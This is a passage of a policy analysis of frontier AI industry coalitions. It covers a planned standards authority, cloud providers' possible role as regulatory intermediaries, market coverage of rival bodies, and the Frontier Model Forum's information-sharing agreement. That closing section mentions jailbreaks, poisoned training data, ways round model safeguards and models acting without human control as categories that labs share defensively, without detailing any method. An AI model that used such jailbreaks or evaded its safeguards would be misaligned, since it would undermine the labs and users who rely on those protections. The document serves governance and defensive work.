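The authority would also fill some of the Accord's gaps. Accord signatories need auditors but have no common qualification for them. They have also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, so the two efforts could either complement each other or compete. Three of the Accord's six companies are planning the authority. The other three are Meta, Nvidia and xAI, whose leaders opposed a regulator or preferred the looser version. If those three would rather write standards at the Accord's meetings, the authority's founders may end up doing the same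 work twice.

### Who would run it, and who would be in it

The labs seem to want political cover from both parties, judging by the names under discussion. For chief executive, the group considered Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI. 李 reported that the group had not yet approached some of these people, so the list reflects the labs' preferences and is little evidence of who would accept.

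Both possible scientific advisers would have conflicts of interest. METR evaluates frontier models, so Barnes would be advising a body that decides who is qualified to do METR's kind of work. Christiano would have ties to the government's testers, to the authority and, through his seat on the board of OpenAI's foundation, to one of the labs. Few experts have this knowledge without such ties, so any regulator of frontier AI would probably face the same difficulty.

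Membership is less settled than the leadership. The authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, much as the Frontier Model Forum's definition of a frontier model helps determine who can join it. 李 reported that Meta and many developers of open models are unlikely to be in the first round of evaluations, though they could come under the standards later if their models become capable enough.

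The first round would probably leave out open-weight models, which would be a strange way to start. Nobody can recall open weights, so testing before release matters most for these models. The labs may have wanted to begin with the companies that had agreed to take part. The developers left out would avoid the cost of the evaluations, but they might have no say while three competitors wrote the rules.

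Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian model developer Cohere, objected to this on 13 September. He accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and said the dispute was over who writes the guardrails and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Gomez has an obvious motive, since Cohere competes with the three labs. But Cohere signed both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments and belongs to Nvidia's alliance, so he isn't objecting to safety promises in general. Ferguson, from the government's side, has similarly warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. Rules that competitors write together also raise antitrust questions.

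A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical for another reason. According to 李, this person told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. The Forum's history gives this some support, since three of its four founders now want a second body.

### Where the plan stands

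By early December 2026 the three companies had not announced the authority's launch, which they hoped would come around the turn of the year. In September some of their representatives were still optimistic about working with the government later, although the authority would start without it. International support is also hard to find. Stan reported that 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September. An authority founded by three American companies on an American model might not satisfy them.

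The Accord's signatories have to hire external auditors by 31 December. If the delay lasts more than a few weeks, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will choose theirs before the authority they are founding has decided what an auditor needs to know. The authority may later have to tell one of them that its auditor does not qualify.

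## What cloud providers bring

An auditor who examines a lab under the White House Accord will have to start from the records the lab provides. The lab's cloud provider has its own records of how many accelerators the lab used and for how long, which it needs for billing. The largest cloud providers also sell labs' models to other businesses, know who those businesses are and can close their accounts.

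*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for using this position. It proposes that governments enlist compute providers, meaning any firm that runs large AI data centres, as intermediaries in regulation, as they already do with banks to fight money laundering. A provider would protect models from theft (securer), store data on its customers and what they use (record keeper), check whether customers' claims about their work are true (verifier), and restrict customers who break the rules (enforcer). The proposal mainly concerns law, and a coalition cannot compel anyone, but its members could do much of the same work voluntarily.

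### Hosting the training of large models

A lab that trains a model in a cloud provider's data centre stores its most valuable asset, the model's weights, on the provider's machines. Heim and colleagues judged that the large providers' usual defences, combined with good security by the customer, are probably enough against opportunistic attackers, but not against well-funded experts. Providers therefore have good reason to join a coalition that shares warnings. Under the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, for example, Amazon can warn several labs at once about an attack on its data centres.

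Oracle is not part of that agreement, although HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* reports that it has a $300 billion computing deal with OpenAI. If intruders got into an Oracle data centre, the Forum's other members might hear about it only from OpenAI, and only if OpenAI's contract with Oracle allowed it to tell them.

The provider can also estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the time the customer had them and the share of peak speed that they usually reach. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips 90 days, running at about a third of their peak speed. Few customers of any cloud provider rent that much, so the provider would need to look closely at only a handful. It can probably also tell training from everyday use of a finished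 model, because the two produce different patterns of network traffic and power use. A customer could disguise the pattern by using the chips less efficiently, but that would add a lot to the cost of a large run.

A coalition could use these records to compare a lab's account of a run with what the host billed, instead of relying on the lab's account alone. The comparison is harder when a lab uses several providers. HotHardware reported that OpenAI has computing deals with AWS, Oracle, Google Cloud and CoreWeave as well as Microsoft's Azure. A coalition that included Amazon, Google and Microsoft still could not see OpenAI's work on Oracle or CoreWeave.

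### Selling other firms' models

Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy access to Anthropic's Claude models through their existing cloud accounts. The provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Bloomberg's account of the company's share-sale filing, carried by Hindustan Times as *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The providers kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025, according to a calculation in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

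Cloud providers have a reach that no lab has, because a safety condition for selling a model in a large marketplace would apply even to developers that belong to no coalition. AWS and Microsoft both added R1, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, to their catalogues within two weeks of its release in January 2025. No American coalition can tell DeepSeek how to test its models, but the two companies could have asked for test results before offering R1. The effect would have been limited, since R1 is an open-weight model that anyone can run on rented machines. Such a condition would mostly affect businesses that want a ready-to-use model.

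Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for models, is also where some misuse will show up first. More than 100,000 customers were using Claude through Bedrock in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Amazon pours $33B into Anthropic*. Around the time of the Accord, AWS and OpenAI launched Bedrock Managed Agents, which lets businesses run OpenAI's agents inside AWS. Asianet Newsable reported that the service has controls for identity, permissions and logging, and that customers' data stays in the cloud environment. AWS may therefore be better placed than OpenAI to notice a customer using agents for an attack. If Amazon were not a member, the Forum's work on jailbreaks would be missing part of the evidence.

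Heim and colleagues excluded these marketplaces from their study by defining compute providers as only those firms that let customers run their own software on the hardware. Their findings on technical feasibility therefore don't necessarily apply to the marketplaces, though they said the same four roles could still help if governments wanted to regulate ready-made models.

Marketplaces also create a conflict of interest, because the three big providers sell their own models alongside everyone else's. The Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic had warned investors that the cloud companies could favour their own models. If Amazon wrote a safety condition that kept a competitor out of Bedrock, outsiders would struggle to tell whether safety was the reason.

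### Knowing the customer

Cloud providers collect names, payment details and usage figures for ordinary business reasons. Banks collect similar information, but the law also requires them to verify customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. Heim and colleagues wanted similar checks for the few customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. They thought providers could probably do this with a rigorous process, though they noted that AI tools were already making fake identity documents more convincing.

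In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to require American cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report any who trained very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so cloud providers have more discretion over whether to check their customers than the order would have given them.

Labs particularly want to identify developers that copy their models by distillation, a practice the Forum has warned Congress about. If the copying goes through a cloud marketplace, the provider holds the account and payment details, while the lab sees the queries at best. Anthropic, however, contracts directly with customers who buy through the marketplaces, according to Reuters, so it presumably knows who most of them are. But a provider that can see several accounts paying from the same source can more easily spot a customer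 hiding behind a shell company.

Within a coalition, providers could warn each other about customers they have removed, so that someone banned from Azure could not just open an account with AWS. This works only if most large providers take part. Someone trying to distill a model would need only one provider outside the coalition, and there are many providers, including specialists such as CoreWeave. Sharing customers' names also raises privacy and antitrust questions. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers exchange the information through technical systems that reveal as little as possible, but left the design of these systems to later research.

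### Refusing or suspending service

Of the powers that Heim and colleagues studied, closing an account is among the easiest to use, because providers already do it. Identifying one dangerous model among a customer's workloads is much harder, and Heim and colleagues judged it impossible in 2024 without looking at the customer's code or data. They suggested that providers write safety requirements into their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a law.

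A cloud provider can sometimes enforce its terms while respecting its customer's privacy. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that the unit had kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had not read the customer's content and had relied on its own business records, including how much storage the ministry used. In this case, though, journalists had told Microsoft where to look. The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move the data to AWS.

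Losing its cloud provider would be far more serious for a lab. Anthropic told investors that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming", the Hindustan Times reported. If a coalition's cloud members promised to suspend any lab that broke the rules, the coalition would have the sanction that voluntary bodies lack. This would be a little like FINRA's power to expel a brokerage, but without a law behind it.

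Suspension would be a hard sanction to use. As with chip makers, a joint refusal to supply a customer risks an antitrust case. The provider would also lose revenue from one of its largest customers if it suspended a frontier lab. Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, almost 11% of its sales, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), a Spanish-language account of TechCrunch's reporting. A threat of suspension is therefore much more believable against a small customer than against the labs that coalitions worry about most. Any large provider outside the coalition could also take on the suspended lab and gain that revenue.

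### Three limits on the cloud as intermediary

To protect privacy, cloud providers do not look at customers' code or data unless the customer agrees, the law compels them or they need to do so to keep their machines running. They can measure the size of a workload, but they cannot check which data went into it or whether the lab ran the safety tests it claimed. Confidential computing, which combines attestation with a sealed area on the chip for the customer's program, may eventually let a provider confirm that a test took place without seeing the model. In 2024 nobody had fully proved the technique in commercial use.

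A second difficulty is that customers can move or split their work. Heim and colleagues compared this to criminals who split a large deposit into many small ones to avoid a bank's reporting limit. They thought a well-chosen limit would make splitting impractical, because each new generation of models needs roughly ten times as much computing as the last. If the limit were slightly above today's models, a developer would have to spread the next one over more than ten providers to stay below it, and few providers have enough chips. The argument also depends on the chips for one training run having to sit close together. Early trials of the AI Alliance's Project Tapestry suggest that distance is still a disadvantage. Customers can also leave for a country with weaker rules, which is why Heim and colleagues thought the scheme would need international agreement.

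The third limit, probably the most serious for today's coalitions, is that a company training models in its own data centres has no outside provider to check it. Heim and colleagues wanted the same rules to apply to in-house computing, and suggested whistleblower schemes or direct inspections in place of a provider's check. Of the Forum's six members, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft run their own large data centres. Only OpenAI and Anthropic depend mainly on other companies for computing, and some of those companies are also part-owners of the two labs.

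The scheme would also harm competition. The checks would be more expensive for small cloud providers than for Amazon, so a strict regime might strengthen the companies it was meant to supervise. Heim and colleagues thought the providers themselves would need oversight, perhaps through licences.

### Financial ties between clouds and labs

Microsoft owned 24% of OpenAI in September 2026, down from about 27% in October 2025, Infobae reported. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Amazon now holds 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon's stake was worth about $159 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, according to a Motley Fool figure cited in International Business Times' *Amazon Stock Falls as AI Sell-Off Hits Anthropic's Biggest Backer*.

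Some cloud providers invest in competing model developers. Amazon, which backs Anthropic, agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Microsoft, which backs OpenAI, has promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

| Cloud provider | Lab | Stake or promised investment | What the lab has agreed to buy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 24% (September 2026) | A further $250 billion of Azure services, agreed in October 2025 | Infobae |
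| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.7% (November 2026) | At least $110 billion through 2036 | Asianet Newsable; Hindustan Times |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.7% (November 2026) | At least $114.5 billion through 2033 | Asianet Newsable; Hindustan Times |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | At least $44.9 billion | Hindustan Times |
| Amazon | OpenAI | Up to $50 billion | $38 billion (November 2025), expanded by $100 billion (February 2026) | The Decoder; HotHardware (first deal) |

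Whether these ties make coalition members less independent depends partly on whether one member can direct another. On paper, Amazon and Google cannot direct Anthropic, because their shares carry no votes except where the law requires it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose financially disinterested trustees can elect a majority of the board, and a company owned by the co-founders that has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Amazon could own 23.8% of Anthropic if it converted all its loan notes into shares, but its holding is capped, and it chose not to waive the cap.

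A subtler problem is that labs and cloud providers depend on each other. Anthropic has promised the three cloud providers at least $269 billion in total, whether or not it uses the computing. It told investors that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute", Reuters reported. Such a lab might hesitate to criticise Amazon's security in front of Amazon's competitors. The providers also have a lot to lose. Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from its Anthropic holding in the first quarter of 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. Microsoft's filings suggest that around 70% of its AI revenue comes from OpenAI, Corden (2026) reported in August.

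The cloud providers and the labs make public choices fairly independently of each other. Of the four firms, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord, and only Microsoft and Amazon joined the Open Secure AI Alliance. Microsoft has also started to compete directly with OpenAI. In 2026 it released seven models of its own, including a reasoning model that it says it trained without using the outputs of anyone else's models.

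But the firms gave up little by making these choices. A harder test would be whether a provider would report or suspend a lab that it partly owned, and there is no public example of that. Heim and colleagues warned that where a provider and a developer have close financial ties, both gain from fast progress and have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". That seems right, at least as a reason for caution. Amazon's records of Anthropic's training runs would be useful to an auditor, but Amazon's word is not an independent check. Oracle's $300 billion contract with OpenAI also gives it a reason to keep OpenAI happy, even though it might look like a more independent source.

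The crossing investments make the Forum less likely to split into a Microsoft–OpenAI camp and an Amazon–Google–Anthropic camp. Because of them, a rule that slowed both leading labs would reduce the value of Amazon's and Microsoft's investments as well as the labs' revenue. Meta appears to be the only member with no shareholding tie to another.

### Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle

The three largest providers have joined many of the same bodies, and Oracle has mostly joined different ones.

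| Body or pledge | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | May 2024 | Founder, July 2023 | Founder, July 2023 | Not a member |
| AI Alliance | Not a founder | Not a founder | Not a founder | Founder, December 2023 |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Founder, July 2024 | Founder, July 2024 | Founder, July 2024 | Not a founder |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Platinum, December 2025 | Platinum, December 2025 | Platinum, December 2025 | Gold, December 2025 |
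| Open Secure AI Alliance | August 2026 | Founder, July 2026 | Not listed | Not a founder |
| White House Accord | Not signed | Not signed | Signed, September 2026 | Not signed |
| Own frontier framework | February 2025 | February 2025 | May 2024 | Unclear |

Google's choices most resemble a lab's, since it signed the Accord and is helping to plan the standards authority. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum and Nvidia's alliance, which suits companies that sell both closed and open models and have little to gain from favoring either.

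Oracle matters because of how much computing it supplies. Its cloud service offers other companies' models, so it could argue that it meets the Forum's capability criterion as a host, as Amazon may have done. It would also need to publish safety guidelines. Because it mainly hosts other firms' models, its guidelines would have to differ from those of current members, which might make them more useful than another version of the existing ones.

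The cloud providers' existing frameworks barely cover the models they host for other developers. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* names dangerous capabilities in weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and commits the company not to deploy a model that crosses a threshold without adequate safeguards. The commitment covers only models that Amazon develops. If a customer uses Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic's policy applies instead. Microsoft's framework also centres on its own most capable models, and Google's comes from Google DeepMind, which trains Gemini. A Forum member could therefore offer an open-weight model from a developer with no framework, and no published framework would apply to it. The provider might still test the model under its internal rules, but it has not made the public commitments that it makes about its own models.

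### Does any coalition regulate members as cloud providers?

The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to requiring safety checks on the models that cloud providers host, though perhaps unintentionally. Applicants must have processes for assessing the safety of "frontier models throughout their lifecycle", and the text does not limit this to models the applicant trained. A strict reading would require Amazon to review Claude before offering it to customers. The members have given no sign that they read it that way, and the criteria do not mention checks on customers or terms for hosted models.

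The other bodies require less of their members. The Accord covers the models a company trains, and neither the AI Alliance nor Nvidia's alliance sets conditions on members' own models. Smaller working groups, particularly at the Coalition for Secure AI, may have gone further in little-noticed guidance, but none of the main entry conditions requires anything of a company because it rents out computers.

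This is a little surprising, because Microsoft, one of the Forum's founders, had proposed such duties in May 2023, two months before the Forum existed. It called for a legal requirement, which it named KY3C, that operators of powerful AI know the cloud on which their models run, know their customers and help the public recognise AI-generated content. Microsoft also wanted governments to license the data centres that run the most powerful models. It may have preferred a law because a law would bind every provider equally, while under a voluntary rule members would lose customers to companies that had not joined.

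A coalition could start smaller, with its cloud members agreeing on what information a developer should publish before its model goes on sale, and labeling the models whose developers had not done so. Each provider could still sell what it liked, which should reduce the antitrust risk, and the labels would give a bank or hospital a reason to ask questions. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already belong to the Forum, and together they host models from most of the leading labs.

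## How much of the industry each coalition covers

Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three cloud providers in the Frontier Model Forum, sold 61% of the world's cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2026. No Forum member is mainly a chip maker. Two measures capture such differences, which a count of members does not show. Coverage is the share of a layer's market that a body's members hold. Overlap is the number of firms that belong to both of two bodies, divided by the number that belong to either. It ranges from 0, when the bodies have no members in common, to 1, when they have the same members.

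### Which bodies share members

The Forum and the White House Accord have six firms each. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are in both, Amazon and Microsoft are only in the Forum, and Nvidia and xAI are only in the Accord. The two coalitions share four of the eight firms across both, an overlap of 0.50.

| Bodies compared | Roster dates | Shared members | Shared / in either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
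| Forum and Accord | September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | 4 / 8 | 0.50 |
| Forum and Open Secure AI Alliance founders | July 2026 | Microsoft | 1 / 42 | 0.02 |
| Accord and Open Secure AI Alliance founders | September and July 2026 | Nvidia, SpaceX (owner of xAI) | 2 / 41 | 0.05 |
| Forum and Open Secure AI Alliance | September and October 2026 | Amazon, Microsoft | 2 / 126 | 0.02 |
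| Accord and Open Secure AI Alliance | September and October 2026 | Nvidia, SpaceX | 2 / 126 | 0.02 |
| AI Alliance founders and Open Secure AI Alliance founders | December 2023 and July 2026 | Dell, Hugging Face, IBM, LangChain, Linux Foundation, Red Hat, ServiceNow | 7 / 87 | 0.08 |

The 37 founders are those Raj listed. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* has nine names missing from Raj's list, including Mistral and Uber. The choice of list makes almost no difference, because Microsoft is the only Forum member on either. The October figures use the 122 names in Nvidia's launch post, which is probably incomplete, since it omits GitLab, a member since October.

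When Amazon joined Nvidia's alliance, the number of firms the alliance shared with the Forum doubled, but the overlap in the table fell from 0.024 to 0.016 because many other companies joined too. Even if all six Forum members belonged to a body of 122, the overlap would be only 0.05. The share of the smaller body's members that belong to the larger one is a more useful measure when the two differ greatly in size. By that measure, the Forum's presence in the alliance rose from one member in six to two in six.

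The Forum and the AI Alliance had no member in common until Meta joined the Forum. By contrast, the three founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI all belong to the Forum and have signed the Accord, so the Authority would start with an overlap of 0.50 with each.

### Shares of the cloud and chip markets

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports cloud figures from the analyst firm Synergy Research Group. Amazon had 26% of a $168 billion market, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Oracle and Alibaba 4% each. SpaceX had 3%, while Anthropic, the cloud specialist CoreWeave and Salesforce had 2% each. Another 12 firms, including OpenAI, IBM and Huawei, had about 1% each. Anthropic and OpenAI add 3 points to the Forum's total because they now sell cloud services.

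The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounted for 62.5% of the computing power of the accelerators the major chip designers shipped between April and June 2026, Google for 25.4%, Amazon for 4.6%, AMD for 4.1% and Huawei for 3.2%, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*.

The table adds up the shares of each body's members. It applies 2026 shares to the AI Alliance's 2023 founders.

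| Body | Largest three cloud providers | Share of cloud market | Chip makers | Share of accelerator computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (September 2026) | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 64% | None | 30%, from Google and Amazon |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Google | 22% | Nvidia | 88% |
| Open Secure AI Alliance founders (July 2026) | Microsoft | 28% | Nvidia | 63% |
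| Open Secure AI Alliance (October 2026) | Amazon, Microsoft | 55% | Nvidia, Intel, Samsung | 67% |
| AI Alliance founders (December 2023) | None | 5% | AMD, Cerebras, Intel | 4%, from AMD |

The Forum covers much of the cloud market, and the Accord covers much of the chip market. The eight firms that belong to at least one of them hold about 67% of the cloud market and 92.5% of accelerator computing power. Nvidia would expand the Forum's coverage far more than any other missing company, raising its share of accelerator computing power from 30% to 92.5%. Oracle would add only 4 percentage points to the Forum's share of the cloud market.

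The alliance's share of the cloud market rose by 27 percentage points between July and October. Amazon accounted for 26 of those points, and the other 84 new members together added about one, as far as Synergy's list shows.

A coalition's coverage can include business over which it has no say. The Accord's 88% is the clearest case, because Nvidia's promises apply to the models it trains and not to the chips it sells.

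Model developers are harder to compare in this way. Some widely used models are free to download, so sales would understate their importance.

### What counts as a share

AI-specific services make up about a third of the cloud market, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). The rest is ordinary computing such as websites and company databases, so a provider's share of AI work could be quite different from its share of the whole market.

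Ownership of AI chips shows more directly who has the computing power. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The first four are the largest owners, and all belong to the Forum. Oracle must therefore hold less than a fifth of the 71%, so the four members' share is between 57% and 71%. Meta is one of the largest owners, but it adds nothing to the Forum's coverage in the table because it sells neither cloud services nor chips on any scale.

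The chip figures depend heavily on whether in-house designs are counted. Google and Amazon design accelerators mainly for their own data centres, although other companies can rent them and Google has begun to sell some. If only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei are counted, Nvidia's share rises to about 90% and the Forum's share falls to zero.

Market shares also depend on how chips are counted. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, based on peak speed. Counting the chips themselves gives Nvidia a smaller share, since many of its rivals' chips are less powerful. The research firm DIGITIMES expects Nvidia to ship 33.1% of the world's 26 million accelerators in 2027, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* (2026). DIGITIMES also forecasts more than 8 million from Google and more than 3 million from Amazon. By that forecast,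 the Forum's members would ship over 42% of all accelerators, more than Nvidia, though none of them is mainly a chip maker.

Growth explains part of the difference between the two sets of figures. Josh You estimated in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips are faster. The Forum's 30% is therefore probably already too low.

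Epoch AI's estimates are also rough. Its 90% confidence intervals mostly extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure, and it is least sure of Amazon's chips. Errors of that size would not erase the difference between the Forum's 30% and the Accord's 88%. They could erase the gap between the 63% and 67% figures for Nvidia's alliance, which depends entirely on the Amazon estimate.

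### Members that count for more or less than one

Both measures count every organization on a roster as a full member. Meta still counts as a founder of the AI Alliance, though it now takes little part in running the group. Without Meta, once again no founder of the Alliance would belong to the Forum.

Counting a subsidiary's membership as its parent's causes bigger errors. If Wiz, which Google agreed to buy, counted as Google, the alliance's share of the cloud market would rise from 55% to 71% and its share of accelerators from 67% to 92.5%. That would be misleading, because Google itself has not joined and a security subsidiary cannot commit its parent's data centres or chips.

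Elon Musk's company causes the opposite problem because it goes by several names. Matching names literally would leave only Nvidia in both the Accord and the alliance's founding list, and the overlap would fall from 0.05 to 0.02.

Unequal votes matter most at the Agentic AI Foundation, where each of the eight Platinum members has a guaranteed board seat. The foundation had 305 members in October, so its overlap with the Forum is at most 0.02. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are all Platinum members, so the Platinum tier and the Forum share five of the nine firms that belong to either, an overlap of 0.56. The foundation's board members therefore come from much the same companies as the people who run the Forum. The foundation also has the widest cloud coverage of any body here, with at least 69% of the market, counting only those five firms, Oracle and Huawei.

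### Chinese firms and their own commitments

No Chinese company belongs to the Forum or has signed the Accord. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, and the state telecoms companies China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom together have about 10% of the world's cloud market, more than twice Oracle's share.

Chinese chip makers matter much more in their home market. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34% of China's market for data-centre accelerators and Huawei had 28%, according to *Çin pazarında yapay zekâ depremi* (2026), a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips there, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000. Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5% and Baidu's Kunlunxin 4%. Epoch AI tracks Huawei but not these smaller designers, so its figures understate Chinese production.

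Lenovo, one of the Chinese members of the Agentic AI Foundation, is also in Nvidia's alliance. The foundation's other Chinese members may find the alliance harder to join. Mark Weatherford of Nvidia told the audience in Prague that there were some companies and organisations "that you may not want to be part of this", Tech.eu reported. He did not name any or mention China.

In December 2024, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese body with close ties to the government and no connection to IBM's AI Alliance, published a set of AI safety commitments. Seventeen companies signed at first, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu AI. Their promises included testing their models by attacking them, protecting data and being more open about what their models can do. American firms made similar promises at the White House in 2023.

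No company that signed the Chinese pledge belongs to the Forum or the Accord. The closest link is Zhipu AI, which signed the pledge and also joined all six Forum members in signing the Seoul commitments. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent together hold about 7% of the world's cloud market, and chips from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei make up 39% of China's accelerator market. Like the Accord, the pledge therefore includes model developers, cloud providers and chip makers.

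Nvidia's share also includes some Chinese computing that is not apparent from its accounts. Chinese customers account for only 2.2% of its reported revenue, but DIGITIMES estimated that China contributes between 15% and 25% of Nvidia's data-centre business when smuggled chips, data centres that Chinese firms have built abroad and computing that they rent remotely are counted. If that is right, a sizeable part of the 88% that the Accord appears to cover runs models for companies that have not signed it.

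## What the rival bodies ask of their members

Microsoft belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, the Open Secure AI Alliance, the Coalition for Secure AI and the Agentic AI Foundation. In June 2026 it also helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to write criteria for assessing AI systems. All five can count Microsoft's large share of the cloud market towards their coverage, but they ask very different things of it. The Forum expects a published plan for catastrophic risks, while the Agentic AI Foundation mainly expects a fee.

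The table compares the bodies as of early December 2026. It leaves out the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which has no members or rules yet.

| Body | Main risks | What it produces | Who checks members | What outsiders can read | If a member falls short | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats; models acting on their own | Private warnings, briefs, technical reports, research grants | Probably the board, on entry | Briefs and reports, but not the warnings | No stated penalty | No separate rule |
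| Open Secure AI Alliance | Attacks on and by AI agents | Open tools, a draft scheme for reporting incidents | Linux Foundation vets applicants | Tools and the draft | No stated penalty | Promotes them and builds tests for them |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Attacks on AI systems and the software they depend on | Security guidance and tools | No check on conduct | The guidance | No stated penalty | Takes no side |
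| AI Alliance | Too few open alternatives; some safety testing | Open code, data and models; lobbying | No check beyond its own projects | Most project work | Can end support for a project | Promotes them |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Agents and tools that do not work together | Shared standards | No check on conduct | The standards | Its agents may not connect to others | Takes no side |
| Appia Foundation | AI systems that buyers and regulators cannot verify | Planned specifications for assessments | Planned third-party assessors | A white paper | Not settled | Not settled |
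| White House Accord | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models that hack | Controls and audits inside each company | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | The text, but not necessarily the audits | No penalty | No separate rule |

Only the Accord requires an outsider to check a company after it has joined. The Forum and the Linux Foundation review applicants before admitting them and then mostly trust them.

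### The Forum's information-sharing agreement

The Forum's members signed their agreement in March 2025, 20 months after its founders promised a secure channel for sharing warnings. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum's staff had spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. In the meantime, the Forum tried a simpler approach and helped notify researchers at the other firms about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's threat reports.

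The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other ways round a model's safeguards.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including who may be behind them and what technical traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as signs that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack or act without human control.

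A chatbot's rude answers or tax law errors would fall outside all of these. The Forum kept the scope narrow so that the warnings reach the technical teams who can act on them.

The agreement also limits what a company may do with a rival's information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. A member that receives a collection of jailbreaks may use it to test its own model, or to generate examples that train the model to resist them. Presumably it may not use a warning about a rival's new capability to work out how to build the same capability.

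By February 2026 the members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the channel to write guidance and build test sets for dual-use prompts, which are questions that could serve either legitimate biology or an attempt to poison people. In May the Forum credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gave no example of a warning that had stopped an attack and did not say how many warnings members had shared. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but a yearly total would reveal little and would show how much members use the channel.

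Nothing public suggests that a member must share anything. The Forum describes the agreement as voluntary and says it enables signatories to share. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment about the Forum, points out that the agreement's full text is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how it will be enforced. A company that kept quiet about an embarrassing flaw might not be breaking any promise. The comment also makes a good case that the channel is still useful, because a lab's lawyers and press officers may let researchers send a worrying result to five other labs when they would never let them publish it.

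The Forum plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier developers. If that works, xAI could receive warnings about jailbreaks without passing the entry test or paying the Forum's fees, which would remove one of the main reasons to join.

The agreement helps developers of closed models most. When Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak, it can add a filter on its own servers and protect every user at once, whereas a developer of open-weight models can fix only the next version.

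### Reports on safety frameworks

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum have published frontier frameworks, and the Forum's technical reports are about how to write and apply them. The Forum issued five of these reports between April 2025 and February 2026. Four cover the main steps of a framework: assessing what a model can do, choosing risks and thresholds, adding safeguards, and bringing in outside assessors. The fifth deals with advanced cyber risks.

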